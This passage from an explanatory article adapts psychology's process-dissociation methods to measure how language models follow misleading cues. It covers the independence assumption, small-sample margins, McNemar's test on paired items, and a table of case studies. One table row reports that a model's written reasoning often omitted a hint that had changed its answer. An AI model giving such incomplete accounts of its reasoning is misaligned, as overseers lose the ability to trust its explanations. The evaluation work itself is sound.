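*ABrox*, a paper on statistical software, compares the two orders in a task where people see a black or white face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool under time pressure. The cue is a racial stereotype. In the process dissociation tree, the stereotype matters only if deliberate control fails, while in the Stroop tree it acts first. For 100 artificial data sets generated from each tree, a statistical comparison nearly always identified the tree that produced the data. The comparison can distinguish the trees because the task has several conditions and the same probability of control has to fit many of them at once.

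### The independence assumption

The main criticism of process dissociation is that it assumes the two processes are independent. Balota describes studies by Curran and Hintzman in which estimates of recollection and familiarity rose and fell together. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over people or words can create such correlations, even if the processes are independent each time a person judges a word. In another experiment by Curran and Hintzman, more study time raised the estimate for recollection but lowered the one for familiarity. Jacoby got the same result with their instructions but not with different ones, which suggests that people had used a strategy the equations didn't allow for.

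A review of 20 studies supports the method. It found that changes such as dividing people's attention altered the recollection estimate by 0.24 on average but the familiarity estimate by only 0.002, which would be unlikely if the two processes were strongly linked.

Independence is doubtful for language models, because a model may use a cue mainly on questions that are hard for it. Shen and colleagues found that names had less effect on a model's predictions of a variable's type when the surrounding code was enough to determine the type.

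An example shows which scores this affects. Suppose half the questions are easy, and a model always gets them right and ignores the cue. On the hard half, it follows the cue 60% of the time and otherwise has a 60% chance of being right. On average, *s* is still 30% and *p* is still 80%. But accuracy on conflict items is now 62%, so estimating *s* from lost accuracy gives only 22.5%. The neutral-conditioned rate would also be 22.5%, because it leaves out many of the hard questions. Aligned accuracy is 92%, so subtracting conflict accuracy from it still gives the correct average *s* of 30%.

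That difference depends on another of Jacoby's assumptions, that each process works the same way in both conditions. A model that detects a contradiction between a name and the code may read more carefully and so follow the name less often on conflict items than on aligned ones.

### Attempts with AI models

*On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) uses a similar method to divide multiple-choice answers among reasoning, guessing and memorised habits about the position of the right option. The method's predictions fitted best on questions that models answered correctly more than 40% of the time. The paper suggests three reasons for the poorer fit on other questions. An option's position may affect the reasoning itself, although the method treats the two as independent. Wrong options may not be equally plausible, so a single guessing rate is too simple. A model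 with partial understanding may be right only some of the time, whereas the method assumes that reasoning always succeeds.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six language models a questionnaire that psychologists designed for a processing tree, which separates concern for consequences, respect for moral norms and a preference for doing nothing. For each type of dilemma, they compared the ratings models gave alone with those they gave in groups. Across all models, groups approved of acting more strongly than single models only when acting both produced the best outcome and respected the norm. They attribute this to greater concern for consequences. But in that type of dilemma, more respect for norms or less preference for inaction would also raise approval. To separate the three, researchers would have to fit the tree to all four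 types of dilemma together.

### How much 45 items can show

Small tests give rough percentages. For a rate near 50% on 45 items, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or about 15 points either way. Estimates of *s* are even less certain. If the invented model answered 45 aligned items and 45 unrelated conflict items, the margin on its *s* of 30% would be about 18 points. Running the same items many times reduces the effect of a model's randomness but doesn't show how the model would do on other items.

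Using matched versions of each item makes a small evaluation more sensitive. Abdelsalam and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores snippets with the same result in both versions and checks whether the changes go mostly one way. When a word changed, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38 correct answers to 29. The reported effect size implies that nine snippets went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all nine going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. A test that treated the two sets of snippets as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.03.

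The pairs also show gains and losses separately, not just the net change. Mistral 7B gave 18 fewer correct answers when the code changed. The effect size implies that it lost 24 correct answers and gained 6, so the changed code helped on some snippets.

McNemar's test shows that accuracy fell, but checking whether the errors favor the cued answer takes a separate test. On 45 conflict items, the invented model would give about 25 correct answers, 16 errors that match the cue and 4 other errors. If accidental errors match the cue a third of the time, the probability of at least 16 matches among 20 errors is about 1 in 40,000. If the cued answer is so plausible that two thirds of errors would match it even without the cue, the probability is 15%.

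The result then depends on *g*, which is hard to estimate from few errors. On 45 neutral items, the model would make nine mistakes, about three of them matching the cue, so the 95% interval for *g* would run from 7% to 70%. The estimate is less certain for stronger models because they make fewer mistakes.

### Two cues with the same answer

None of these formulas can separate two cues that predict the same answer. The buggy bracket checker looked like a standard program and was named `correct_bracketing`, and both cues suggest the standard output. In the game that Jev played, the tempting action had both the highest average payoff and the best worst case.

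Suppose a model follows a function's name on 20% of questions and the code's familiar look on 12.5% of the rest. Then *s* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30, the same as if the model followed a single cue on 30% of questions. If the two cues act independently, hiding the name would lower *s* to 0.125. But if either cue alone is enough to mislead the model on the same questions, hiding one at a time would not change *s*, and each cue would seem to have no effect.

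Testers can avoid this mistake by writing four versions of each item: with both cues, only the first, only the second, and neither. Where possible, it is better to make the cues predict different wrong answers, so that testers can see which cue each error matches.

### The cases side by side

The strongest conclusion from each case depends on the answers the test allowed and on what the researchers compared the results with:

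| Source of the cue | Possible answers | Baseline | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of another object | 16 categories | None in the ratio, but the networks had recognised the original photographs | On these pictures, the 2018 networks matched texture more often than shape |
| Word overlap between sentences | Two labels | Aligned pairs, with ordinary sentence pairs as a partial check | Older models accepted most overlapping pairs whatever they meant, through overlap or a preference for "entailment" |
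| Wording of a reflection puzzle | Any number | None for accidental matches | davinci-003 gave the predicted wrong number far too often for accident |
| Highest average payoff in a game | Three actions | Aligned games and an even spread of errors | Jev responded to average payoffs or something close to them |
| Short distance or another everyday cue | Two actions | Minimal pairs | Some models missed unstated requirements, and all ten did worse when the requirement no longer applied |
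| False word in a code snippet | Program outputs, sometimes only two | The same snippet with an accurate word | One word changed what four small models predicted, but its effect on ordinary code is unknown |
| False comment or print statement | Program outputs | The unedited program | False text lowered accuracy, but the scores don't show whether answers matched it |
| Resemblance to a standard program | Program outputs, sometimes only two | Inputs on which the bug makes no difference | Models often predicted the standard output, because of the code's look or its name |
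| Usual meanings of operators | Final values of variables | Unfamiliar symbols | Old meanings probably caused most of the loss on short programs |
| Option credited to an expert or other source | Usually ten options | The question without the claim | An unsupported claim could displace a correct answer, which may or may not have been unreasonable |
| Hint in a question with written reasoning | Multiple-choice options | The question without the hint, in some studies with a correction for chance | Reasoning often left out a hint that had changed the answer, at a rate that depends on the definition of disclosure |
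| Digits that stand for colours in a grid puzzle | A complete grid | The same puzzles with symbols, for one later model | Models sometimes stated an unintended rule with a correct grid, but may not have used it |
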